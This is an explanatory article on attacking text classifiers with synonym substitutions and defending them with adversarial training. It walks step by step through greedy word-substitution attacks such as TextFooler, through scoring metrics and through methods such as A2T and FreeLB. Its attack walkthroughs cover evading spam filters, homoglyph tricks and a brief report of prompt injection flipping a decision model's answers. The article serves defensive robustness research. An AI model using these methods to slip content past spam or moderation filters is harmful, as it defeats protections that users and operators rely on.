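# Adversarial training, input randomisation and synonym encoding as defences for language models, and what they cost

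## How word-substitution attacks work and how defences are scored

Adversarial training, synonym encoding and input randomisation defend language models against small input changes meant to mislead them. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs altered in this way. Synonym encoding gives words of similar meaning a shared code before the model reads them, and input randomisation classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. In work on language, researchers have applied these defences mainly to text classifiers, which assign a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam".

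A classifier can sort ordinary messages almost without error and still change its answer when someone replaces two or three words with synonyms. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gets it wrong even though the correct label hasn't changed. A word-substitution attack searches for synonym replacements that produce an adversarial example. A spammer could use this attack to get a message past a filter.

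### Classifiers, embeddings and synonym sets

A classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Layers of arithmetic turn the embeddings into one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. Much of the research uses BERT, a model Google released in 2018, which developers fine-tune, or train further, for each task.

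An attacker needs a list of permitted replacements for each word, called its synonym set. Attackers usually take the word's nearest neighbours among word vectors, measured by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths). Ordinary vectors work poorly for this because antonyms such as "good" and "bad" occur in the same contexts and so lie close together. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses counter-fitted vectors, which keep synonyms close and antonyms apart.

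The attacker also has to keep the new text close to the old one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of text defences, state the task as finding a text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where f is the classifier, y the correct label of the original text x, and Sim a similarity score between 0 and 1. They compute Sim with a program that turns whole sentences into vectors, and set ε at 0.84. They also allow at most 50 synonyms per word, and cap the share of words an attacker may change at 30% for short news items and 10% for long film reviews. Whether texts within these limits really keep their meaning is disputed.

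### A greedy attack, step by step

In an invented example, a classifier labels the ten-word review "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful" positive with a score of 0.92, and the attacker can see that score.

1. The attacker deletes each word in turn and notes how far the score falls. Without "wonderful" it drops to 0.55, and without "acting" to 0.84. Without "thin" it goes up. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, write this importance as I(w) = f(x) − f(x without w), where f stands for the score of the correct label.
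2. Starting with the most important word, the attacker tries its synonyms one at a time and keeps the one that lowers the score most. "Terrific" in place of "wonderful" brings it to 0.63. The label is still positive, so the attacker leaves "terrific" in and goes on to "acting".
3. "Performing" in place of "acting" brings the score to 0.47. The label flips to negative and the search stops, with two words out of ten changed.

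The procedure is greedy because it settles each word before moving to the next and never goes back, which keeps the number of queries manageable. Ten words with ten synonyms each, any of which can also be left unchanged, give 11^10 possible texts, or about 26 billion. The greedy search tries each synonym at most once, which takes 10 × 10 = 100 queries to the classifier, plus one to score the original and ten to rank the words. For a film review of 208 words with 50 synonyms each, the number of possible texts has 356 digits, while the greedy search needs at most about 10,400 queries. It usually needs far fewer because it stops at the first success. Li and colleagues found that the TextFooler attack used an average of 488 queries per film review against an undefended BERT.

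Greedy search is fast, but it can lock in a choice that rules out a pair of substitutions that would flip the label together, even though neither looks promising alone (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *LBA*). A text that survives a greedy attack may therefore still have an adversarial version.

Edits made without any search do much less damage. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) applied a fixed series of changes to a handful of spam messages, writing "netw0rk cust0mer" for "network customer", adding stray spaces and appending a polite closing phrase. The spam filter, a small BERT-type model with 98.75% accuracy, still caught every message. This was a small teaching exercise, but the same pattern appears in larger models.

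### The common attacks

Five attacks recur in the literature, and all of them follow the greedy pattern. They differ mostly in where the replacements come from.

- **PWWS** orders words by combining their importance with the change in the classifier's probability, as *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes it, and takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database.
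- **TextFooler** ranks words by the drop in score and takes synonyms from neighbouring word vectors, as in the example above.
- **BERT-Attack** hides a word and uses BERT's own predictions for the gap as candidates, so that they fit the sentence.
- **TextBugger** mixes levels: for each important word it tries inserting, deleting or swapping characters, a visually similar character, and a similar word, and keeps whichever hurts the classifier most.
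- **DeepWordBug** works on characters only, turning important words into typos.

Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that a spelling checker can undo many character-level edits. Word substitutions are a different problem for a defender, because a well-chosen synonym contains no spelling error to correct.

### What the attacker can see

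An attacker who has the model's weights (the white-box setting) can calculate how the model's error responds to a small change in each embedding. This ranks all the words at once, without a separate query for each. TextBugger has a version that works this way.

More often the attacker can only send texts and read the results. If the results include scores, the procedure above applies unchanged. If they include only the label, the first step fails because deleting one word seldom flips the label, so most words look equally unimportant. Many label-only attacks therefore replace random words with random synonyms until the label flips, then put original words back as long as the label stays wrong. Liang and colleagues instead look for a small group of words that keeps the label the same however the rest of the text changes, and then attack those words.

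Hiding a classifier's scores does not by itself protect it. Guo and colleagues found that, with only 50 queries per text on short film reviews, label-only attacks flipped 90.66% of BERT's answers, while TextFooler, which has access to the scores, flipped 13.69%. TextFooler uses many of those 50 queries to rank words, and its rate rose to 73.24% with 150 queries.

Such percentages depend heavily on what the attacker may change, so they are hard to interpret without the limits on words, synonyms and queries. Both studies tested LeapAttack, a label-only method, against BERT on the same collection of film reviews with 100 queries. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 93.57%, while Liang and colleagues report 37.6%. The successful texts had 17% of their words changed in the first study and 5% in the second, which probably explains most of the gap.

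### How researchers score a defence

Defences are scored mainly on five measures, and ten invented test texts are enough to show how the measures differ. Each text has ten words, each with ten synonyms, so a failed attack uses all 111 queries.

| Text | Answer on the unaltered text | Answer after the attack | Queries | Proof that no allowed change flips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | 40 | no |
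| 2 | right | wrong | 55 | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | 60 | no |
| 4 | right | wrong | 72 | no |
| 5 | right | wrong | 80 | no |
| 6 | right | wrong | 80 | no |
| 7 | right | right | 111 | no |
| 8 | right | right | 111 | yes |
| 9 | right | right | 111 | yes |
| 10 | wrong | not attacked | – | no |

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly, here nine of ten, or 90%. *Accuracy under attack* is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack, here three of ten, or 30%. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempted texts that the attack causes the model to misclassify. The attacker did not attempt text 10, which the model already misclassified, so the rate is six of nine, or 67%. *Query count* is the average number of queries per attempted text, here 720 divided by nine, or 80. A higher count means the attack takes more effort.

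*Certified accuracy* is the share of texts for which a proof guarantees a correct answer under every allowed change, here two of ten, or 20%. Accuracy under attack is 30% because it also counts text 7, which survived one search but might not survive a better one. The model's true accuracy against the strongest possible attacker therefore lies between 20% and 30%. Most defences come with no proof of this kind. Li and colleagues list two ways to get one: randomised smoothing, a form of input randomisation, and interval bound propagation, which computes the range of outputs a network can give for a range of inputs.

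An attack's success rate can make a weak model look more robust than it is. If an attack cuts one classifier's accuracy from 90% to 30% and another's from 60% to 30%, its success rate is 67% against the first and 50% against the second. The second looks more robust, but it gets no more texts right under attack and fewer right without one. In a real example from Gidatkar and colleagues, BERT classified 48 of 100 short texts correctly and TextFooler flipped 45 of those, for a success rate of 93.75% and an accuracy under attack of 3%. The task had two labels, so 48% is no better than guessing, and the result is weak evidence about a properly trained BERT.

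Li and colleagues provide a sounder baseline. The clean accuracy of their undefended BERT was 94.5% on news items, and TextFooler reduced it to 19.1%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 10.3% under TextFooler and to 5.3% under TextBugger. The reviews are longer, which gives the attacker more words to change.

### How current models fare

Newer models can classify text without any training for the task, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user describes the labels in a prompt, and the model replies with one of them. Liang and colleagues attacked several such classifiers, using at most 100 queries per text and seeing only the labels they returned. The table gives the attack's success rates on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and on longer reviews of businesses (Yelp).

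| Model | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 30.6% | 9.7% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 54.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, zero-shot | 52.6% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 29.6% | 3.9% |

The newer models, used zero-shot, were easier to fool than BERT. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 was about as easy to fool as BERT on the short sentences and harder to fool on the long reviews. The low attack success rates on Yelp are partly due to the query budget, since 100 queries can test only a few of the possible substitutions in a text of about 150 words.

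Larger models resist unguided edits almost completely. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An existing attack that adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases following preset instructions succeeded at most 1.15% of the time. The paper's own attack uses one language model to work out why the target gave its answer and another to rewrite the text accordingly, for up to eight rounds. It flipped between 47% and 97% of GPT-4o's correct answers, depending on the dataset, at an average cost of seven cents per text. This attack can rewrite the text freely rather than only substitute words, and a language model judged whether the rewrites stayed similar to the original. The contrast still fits the small spam filter result that feedback from the target matters more than the kind of edit.

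Older attacks can still work when they get feedback from the model they target. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models that grade scientific papers, TextFooler was the most effective attack for raising scores, with a success rate of up to 95% on GPT-4o. The effect is smaller when the feedback comes from a different model. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested attacks on a classifier built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. DeepWordBug changed the classifier's answers on 25% of test texts, and TextFooler on 15.6%. The same altered texts lowered GPT-4o's performance by a relative 11% and 3% respectively, both approximate figures.

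The latest measurements cover decision models, which appeared in 2026 and return a choice, a probability or a rating instead of written text. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu et al., 2026) tested the best-known one, Jev, with attacks that included DeepWordBug and TextFooler. On 50 film-review sentences, at least one attack succeeded against 93.9% of the answers Jev had got right. The figure fell to 73.5% when attacks counted only if two other language models could still recover the original label from the altered text, a check that excludes edits that changed the correct answer. Five other decision models were given the same altered texts, without searching for new edits to fool them, and lost between 17% and 39% of their correct answers after the check.

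Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, tested the same version of Jev and found it much steadier than Lan and colleagues had. Synonyms, paraphrases or a new order of the options flipped at most 9.1% of its correct decisions, while resending an unchanged request flipped 0.17%. The results differ partly because Lan and colleagues count a text as lost if any of their attacks succeeds, whereas Hu and colleagues score each method separately. The task also matters, as Lan and colleagues' attacks succeeded only 3.3% of the time when Jev had to pick the right software function for a request.

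Direct prompt injection, by comparison, flipped 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions in Hu and colleagues' tests. Prompt injection hides a command in material a model is meant to process, such as a web page or a customer's message, so that the model follows the command instead of doing its task. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

### Where each defence acts

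A defender can intervene at several points between the input text and the predicted label. Adversarial training changes the model's weights. The developer alters training texts, or their embeddings, to raise the model's error, and trains the model to classify them correctly. The finished classifier runs as before, but replacing "wonderful" with "terrific" should change its score less.

Synonym encoding uses a lookup table to map a word and its synonyms to the same code before the text reaches the model, so substituting one for another does not change what the model computes. This works only if the attacker's synonym shares a code with the original word, and the defender cannot choose the attacker's synonym set.

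With input randomisation, the defender might make a hundred copies of the review, delete or replace words at random in each, classify every copy, and then average the scores or take a vote. The attacker's "terrific" survives in only some of the copies, and it flips the combined answer only if it changes the model's output on enough of them.

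## Adversarial training on altered text

A developer can harden a classifier by attacking it and then training it on the texts that fooled it. Researchers call this adversarial data augmentation. In the earlier film-review example, the developer would add the review with "terrific" and "performing" to the training set, labelled positive like the original, and retrain the classifier.

### The procedure and its choices

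1. Train the classifier on the original labelled texts.
2. Run a word-substitution attack against it on some or all of those texts, and keep the altered versions that flip its answer.
3. Give each altered version the label of its original and add it to the training set.
4. Train on the enlarged set, either from the beginning or from the current weights.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, write the goal as finding the weights θ that minimise the average of

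L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y).

L is the loss, which measures the model's error on text x with correct label y. A is the attack, which returns an altered text, and α sets how much the altered texts count. The attack's output depends on the model's weights, θ, so the right altered texts for the current model change whenever training changes the weights.

The choice of attack determines which edits the model learns to ignore and whether the added labels are correct. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found that TextFooler's own rules let it replace "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. Keeping the old label for that text would train the classifier on an error. They therefore allowed changes to only 10% of the words, kept each word's part of speech, and rejected substitutes that a language model scored as making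 the sentence much less probable. Human readers then labelled 96% of the attacked long film reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals.

Attacking the whole training set is unnecessary. Yoo and Qi varied the share of the training set they attacked from 0 to 100% on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, and got the most robust BERT at 20%. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also found that adding more altered texts did not reliably increase robustness. It matters more whether the developer makes the altered texts once or keeps making new ones.

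### Why examples made once go stale

An adversarial example exploits weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and attacked it with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 3.48%. They then fine-tuned a second copy, changing only the random seed. The second copy scored 76.64% on the texts that had fooled the first. But its accuracy fell to 1.64% when TextFooler attacked it directly, so it was just as vulnerable as the first copy, but to different alterations.

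A classifier retrained on a fixed set of altered texts can thus get most of that set right and still fail against a new search. Ivgi and Berant measured how much it helps to refresh the set during training. In their one-off version, they attacked a trained model once and retrained it. In the refreshed version, half of every training batch consisted of texts altered to fool the model at that step. Their attack, a best-first search, can return to combinations of changes it passed over earlier. They also tried adding 12 randomly altered copies of each text, without any search. The table gives accuracy under attack on IMDB and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage.

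| Training | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| 12 random copies per text | 60.1% | 63.0% | 11.5× |
| Attacked texts, made once | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| Attacked texts, refreshed every step | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

Refreshing the attacked texts during training gave clearly the best results, and clean accuracy on IMDB rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.2%. Random copies also beat one-off attacked texts at about a fifth of the training time, which is a more awkward result for earlier work. Even under Ivgi and Berant's strict rules, an average IMDB review has about 2 × 10^64 permitted versions. One attacked version per review covers almost none of them, and it was made to fool a model the developer is about to replace.

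Si and colleagues, however, got worse results from making new altered texts before each epoch (one pass through the training data) than from making a single batch. Under the PWWS attack, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a more heavily pre-trained relative of BERT, was 28.78% on SST-2 with refreshed texts and 41.85% with texts made once. They suspect that the model had hardly learned the task in the first epochs, so the texts that fooled it were not difficult. If so, a developer should start refreshing only after some ordinary training.

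### Why searching over text is slow

Adversarial training came to language from image recognition, where generating new adversarial examples takes much less computation. Shifting every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that raises the loss still produces an image, and finding that direction takes one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. A similar shift in a word's embedding usually lands on a point that corresponds to no word. Some methods train on these shifted embeddings anyway, without producing readable text. To get real words, an attack has to try substitutes, running the classifier on one candidate after another.

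TextFooler queries the classifier an average of 488 times per film review, so attacking 20,000 training reviews once would take about 9.8 million forward passes. An ordinary epoch on those reviews takes 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes. Most attacks also run a second neural network to check that the new text keeps its meaning, which adds more computation.

### A2T

Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to reduce this computation while still producing real text. It works like TextFooler but uses components that need less compute.

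The largest saving comes from ranking the words. Deleting each word in turn, as TextFooler does, can take hundreds of runs of the classifier for a long review. A2T calculates the importance of word i as

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇L(θ, x, y)‖₁, with the gradient ∇ taken with respect to the word's embedding eᵢ.

The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, which measures how fast the loss changes with that number. A2T adds up the absolute values of these entries for each word. The larger a word's total, the more a small change to that word could hurt the classifier. One forward and one backward pass give the totals for every word in the text. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces.

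A2T then goes down the ranking and replaces words with their nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, taken from a precomputed list. A substitute must have the same part of speech, and the new text must be similar enough to the old, as measured by a small model, DistilBERT. DistilBERT needs about a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder, which takes up to 9 GB.

TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, and A2T took 5,988. TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for three quarters of A2T's saving. A2T is still slow, at six seconds per review. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 reviews and attacked 20% of them before each adversarial epoch. Those 4,000 attacks would take about 6.7 hours with A2T and about 19 hours with TextFooler. A2T takes longer in practice because it replaces every failed attempt with a new text.

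They trained each model for one ordinary epoch and then three adversarial ones. They made new texts before each epoch rather than at every step because the attack's helper models and the classifier being trained do not fit together on one graphics processor.

The training worked well against the attack it used. It cut the attack's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDB, from 25.4% to 11.5% on Yelp, and from 53.3% to 15.6% on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The gain was smaller on MR, a set of short film reviews, where the rate fell from 20.9% to 13.2%. These rates are low even for the undefended model because Yoo and Qi strictly limited what the attack could change.

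The training changed clean accuracy by at most about half a point across BERT and RoBERTa on the four datasets. Accuracy rose in six of the eight cases, and both exceptions were on SNLI. Yoo and Qi also tested each model on a related dataset it had not trained on. Accuracy there also rose in six of eight cases, but the largest change was a drop from 90.60% to 88.45%, for BERT trained on MR and tested on Yelp. The largest gain was from 88.31% to 89.24%, for BERT trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB.

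The source of the substitute words mattered more. When Yoo and Qi tested a variant that took them from BERT's predictions for a hidden word, as BERT-Attack does, clean accuracy on SNLI dropped from 90.29% to 87.87%. A predicted word fits the sentence but may not mean the same as the original. Both "wonderful" and "awful" fit "The acting is truly ___", so replacing one with the other puts the altered text into training with the wrong label.

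In other tests, adversarial training has reduced accuracy on clean text. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) trained toxicity classifiers on three clean texts for every adversarial one. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, clean accuracy fell by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements, clean accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy on adversarial texts rose by 45.3 and 58.9 points. The paper attributes the difference to the Jigsaw classifier's dependence on a few components, which the extra training disturbs. A developer therefore cannot assume from A2T's results that adversarial training will preserve clean accuracy on a new task.

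### Fast gradients and logit pairing

A2T uses the gradient to rank words but still runs the classifier to choose among substitutes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, use it for both. They estimate how much the loss rises when a synonym ŵ replaces a word w as

(ŵ − w) · ∇L,

where ŵ and w stand for the two words' embeddings and ∇L is the gradient at w.

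Suppose embeddings had only two entries and the gradient at "wonderful" were (0.5, −0.2). If "terrific" differs from "wonderful" by (0.4, 0.1), the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.18. If "superb" differs by (0.1, −0.3), it is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. The method ranks "terrific" higher without running the classifier on either altered text. A single backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of every synonym of every word. The method makes the substitution with the highest estimate, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label flips, changing at most a quarter of the words.

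Wang and colleagues timed attacks on 200 news items against an LSTM, a type of network that was common before BERT. Their own attack took 29 seconds, the next fastest took 643, and PWWS took 28,203. Their attack is fast enough to generate new altered texts throughout training, which they argue is necessary for a large gain from adversarial training.

They also add a term to the loss. A classifier's raw scores for the labels, before it converts them to probabilities, are its logits. Logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits for a text and those for its altered copy:

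½ L(x) + ½ L(x_adv) + ½ ‖F(x) − F(x_adv)‖,

where F gives the logits and x_adv is the altered copy. The first two terms ask for the right answer on both texts. The third also asks for the same scores, so the model gains nothing by being confident about the original and barely correct on the copy.

On news items, five attacks cut the accuracy of an undefended convolutional network, another older design, to between 30.0% and 72.0%. Adversarial training alone kept it between 75.0% and 85.5%. Adding logit pairing raised it to 88.0% under every attack, compared with 89.0% on the same texts unaltered. Clean accuracy on the full test set fell from 92.3% to 91.8%. Logit pairing added less on the LSTM, where adversarial training alone already kept accuracy at 83% or above. An extra term that helps with images does not necessarily help with text. TRADES, a variant that works well on images, left the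 convolutional network with 33.5% accuracy under PWWS, lower than the 37.5% it had with no defence.

These numbers are striking, but each comes from only 200 test texts, and Wang and colleagues tested no model of BERT's type. Ivgi and Berant point out an obstacle to using such models. When a model splits words into pieces, a one-piece word and a two-piece substitute have no single pair of embeddings to subtract. A2T avoids this problem by using gradients only for the ranking.

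### Mixing examples

Si and colleagues took a different route to the shortage of adversarial examples. Instead of searching faster, their method, MixADA, gets more training material out of each text found. It starts from one batch of attacked texts and blends pairs of training examples with mixup, a technique from image recognition:

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

The program draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 for each blend. With λ = 0.7, blending a positive review with an attacked negative one gives a new example whose label is 70% positive and 30% negative. Words cannot be averaged, so Si and colleagues average the lists of numbers that BERT computes for the two texts in one of its upper layers. Either text may be an original or an attacked copy. Training on these blends teaches the model to change its answer gradually, rather than abruptly, between known examples.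 *Adapters Mixup* (2024) notes that ordinary adversarial training is the extreme case in which the attacked text always gets all the weight.

On IMDB, the TextFooler attack cut RoBERTa's accuracy to 6.35%. Adding attacked texts to the training data raised it to 12.50%, training on mixtures of the original texts raised it to at most 22.34%, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.84%. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 97.54% to 97.13%. BERT gained much less, rising from 1.64% to 17.42% with the better of two ways of mixing texts. Under the PWWS attack, adding attacked texts alone slightly lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the same reviews, from 28.07% with no defence to 24.80%, while the combination raised it to 55.12%. The IMDB tests used 488 reviews. The best distribution for the mixing ratio λ varied between datasets with no clear pattern, so a developer has to tune it for each task.

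### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

The standard objection to adversarial training is that it protects a model only against the attack used in training. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the benefit as robustness to the types of attack used in training. How well the model resists a new attack depends on how much that attack differs from the one it was trained on.

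Protection carries over well to a new search procedure if the permitted synonyms stay the same and the developer refreshed the examples. Ivgi and Berant trained BERT on refreshed TextFooler examples from IMDB. Its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 69.7% under their best-first search, and from 54.1% to 73.7% under a genetic algorithm, which breeds altered texts over many generations. With TextFooler examples made once, accuracy under the two searches reached only 52.5% and 56.7%, and accuracy against random substitutions fell from 73.1% to 67.7%.

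Yoo and Qi ran a harder test using four published attacks, each with its own rules. The attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BAE (which takes substitutes from BERT's predictions) and PSO (which takes them from HowNet, a hand-built dictionary). The table shows attack success rates on BERT after ordinary training and after A2T.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
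| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Fifteen of the 16 attack success rates fell, including those for attacks that use other dictionaries, so the strict form of the objection is wrong. But on MR and SNLI most rates barely changed. TextFooler draws on the same kind of word vectors as A2T and still fooled the A2T-trained model on 92.2% of SNLI texts, probably because its limits are looser. Testing only on old examples would have hidden this weakness. The A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 93.96% of the TextFooler-altered IMDB texts that had fooled the undefended model, yet a fresh TextFooler attack still succeeded 66.0% of the time.

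Ahmed and five co-authors built attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers in *destroR* (2025), and a later version of the paper adds adversarial training. One attack paraphrases the whole sentence, another translates it into a different language and back, and a third swaps single words for a language model's predictions. The team trained five models on paraphrases, on back-translations, or on all attack families together, and tested them on four datasets. The table gives average attack success rates after training.

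| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

The word-swap attack almost never succeeded under any of the three kinds of training. Models trained on back-translations resisted paraphrases slightly better than models trained on paraphrases did, which is not what we would expect if training protected mainly against its own attack. Training on everything gave the lowest success rates, though never by more than 4.5 points, and the team ran each experiment with a single random seed. They didn't report matching results for undefended models, so the table ranks the three kinds of training without showing how much any of them helped. The choice of model mattered more than the kind of training.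 The BAE attack succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT.

Protection weakens most when the new attack works by a different mechanism. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained spam filters on some attacks and tested them on others. Robustness carried over almost completely to edits of the same class, but the filters were much less robust to homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". A reader sees the same word, but the filter receives different tokens. They propose combining an adversarially trained filter with others that split text into tokens differently, and letting a minority of them flag a message as spam. This catches more altered spam, but the settings that catch the most also block more legitimate messages.

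## Adversarial training on word embeddings

A developer can avoid the slow search for substitute words by altering a text's embeddings, since these can change by any amount. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) introduced this approach for text classifiers.

### The min-max objective

The developer wants weights that keep the loss low even after the most damaging small change to the embeddings. Li and colleagues write this goal as

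min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ].

As before, x is a text with correct label y, and L is the loss of the classifier f, whose weights are θ. The other symbols mean the following.

- D is the distribution the labelled texts come from, and E is the average over it.
- X holds the embeddings of the text's tokens, one row per token.
- δ, the perturbation, is a table of numbers with the same shape as X. Training adds it to X.
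- ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- ε is the bound, the largest size allowed.

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the δ that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible. The objective assumes that no perturbation within the bound changes the correct label. It also applies a single bound to all the tokens together, so a perturbation spread evenly over 100 tokens can move each of them by only ε/10.

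### Projected gradient ascent

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so training approximates it with projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start δ at zero or at small random values.
2. Run the classifier on X + δ and compute the loss. A backward pass then gives g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest.
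3. Divide g by its own length, multiply it by a step size a, and add the result to δ.
4. If ‖δ‖ is now larger than ε, shrink δ until its size is exactly ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights to lower the loss at the final X + δ.

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "wonderful" is at (1.0, 1.0), "superb" at (1.1, 0.7) and "terrific" at (1.4, 1.1). The step size is 0.2, the bound is 0.3, and the gradient at "wonderful" is (0.4, −0.3). The gradient's length is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, so the first step moves the embedding by 0.2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.16, −0.12). If the gradient keeps its direction, a second step brings the total perturbation to (0.32, −0.24). Its length of 0.4 exceeds the bound, so the projection multiplies it by 0.3/0.4, giving (0.24, −0.18). The embedding ends up at (1.24, 0.82), which matches none of the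 three words.

No word has that embedding, so an attacker who can only send text cannot produce it. The nearest word, "superb", is 0.18 away. "Superb" is 0.32 from "wonderful", and "terrific" is 0.41 from "wonderful", so both lie outside the bound. Training therefore includes an input that such an attacker cannot send, but omits the two substitutions they would try.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who alters embeddings as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because the first can make changes that no text edit can reproduce. As the example shows, this is true only if the bound on those changes is wide enough to include the embeddings of real substitute words.

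### FreeLB: using every step

Each step of PGD takes a forward and a backward pass, and the weights change only after the last step. The backward pass that gives the gradient for δ can also give the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, but plain PGD uses the weight gradient only at the end. Zhu and colleagues' method, FreeLB ("free large-batch"), uses the weight gradient from every step. With three steps, it works as follows.

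1. Choose a small random perturbation δ₀. Compute both gradients at X + δ₀, save a third of the one for the weights, and use the other to move to δ₁.
2. Do the same at X + δ₁, and move to δ₂.
3. Do the same at X + δ₂. Add up the three saved parts and update the weights once.

The classifier therefore learns from three versions of each text per update, as if the batch were three times as large. An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the weights after every step, so each perturbation had been computed for weights that had since changed. FreeLB avoids this by updating the weights only after all the steps are done.

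FreeLB also keeps the dropout pattern fixed across steps. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so a new pattern at each step would mean attacking a different network each time. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large scored 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB and changing patterns, and 88.1% with FreeLB and a fixed pattern.

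Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, not to stop attackers. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. They tested robustness only in embedding space, by measuring how much the loss could rise within a small distance of each text. On a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary training, 0.00014 after FreeLB and 0.0128 after plain PGD. The rise after PGD was about twenty times that after ordinary training. They ran no word-substitution attacks, so these results don't show how well FreeLB resists them.

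### FreeLB++: removing the bound

Li and colleagues did run such attacks, and suspected that the usual bound, around 0.01, was too tight. Their version, FreeLB++, drops the projection and takes more steps. The perturbation still can't grow without limit. Because PGD divides the gradient by its own length, each step adds a vector of length a. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so if δ starts at zero, then after t steps

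‖δ_t‖ ≤ ‖δ_(t−1)‖ + a ≤ ‖δ_(t−2)‖ + 2a ≤ … ≤ t · a.

A random start adds its own length to this limit. The perturbation reaches t · a only if every step goes in the same direction. In the two-number example, three steps of 0.2 could cover 0.6, enough to reach either synonym. The number of steps thus limits the perturbation in place of the bound.

The table shows Li and colleagues' results for BERT on news items as they varied the bound. Without a defence, BERT's clean accuracy was 94.5%, which fell to 19.1% under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack.

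| Method | Bound ε | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
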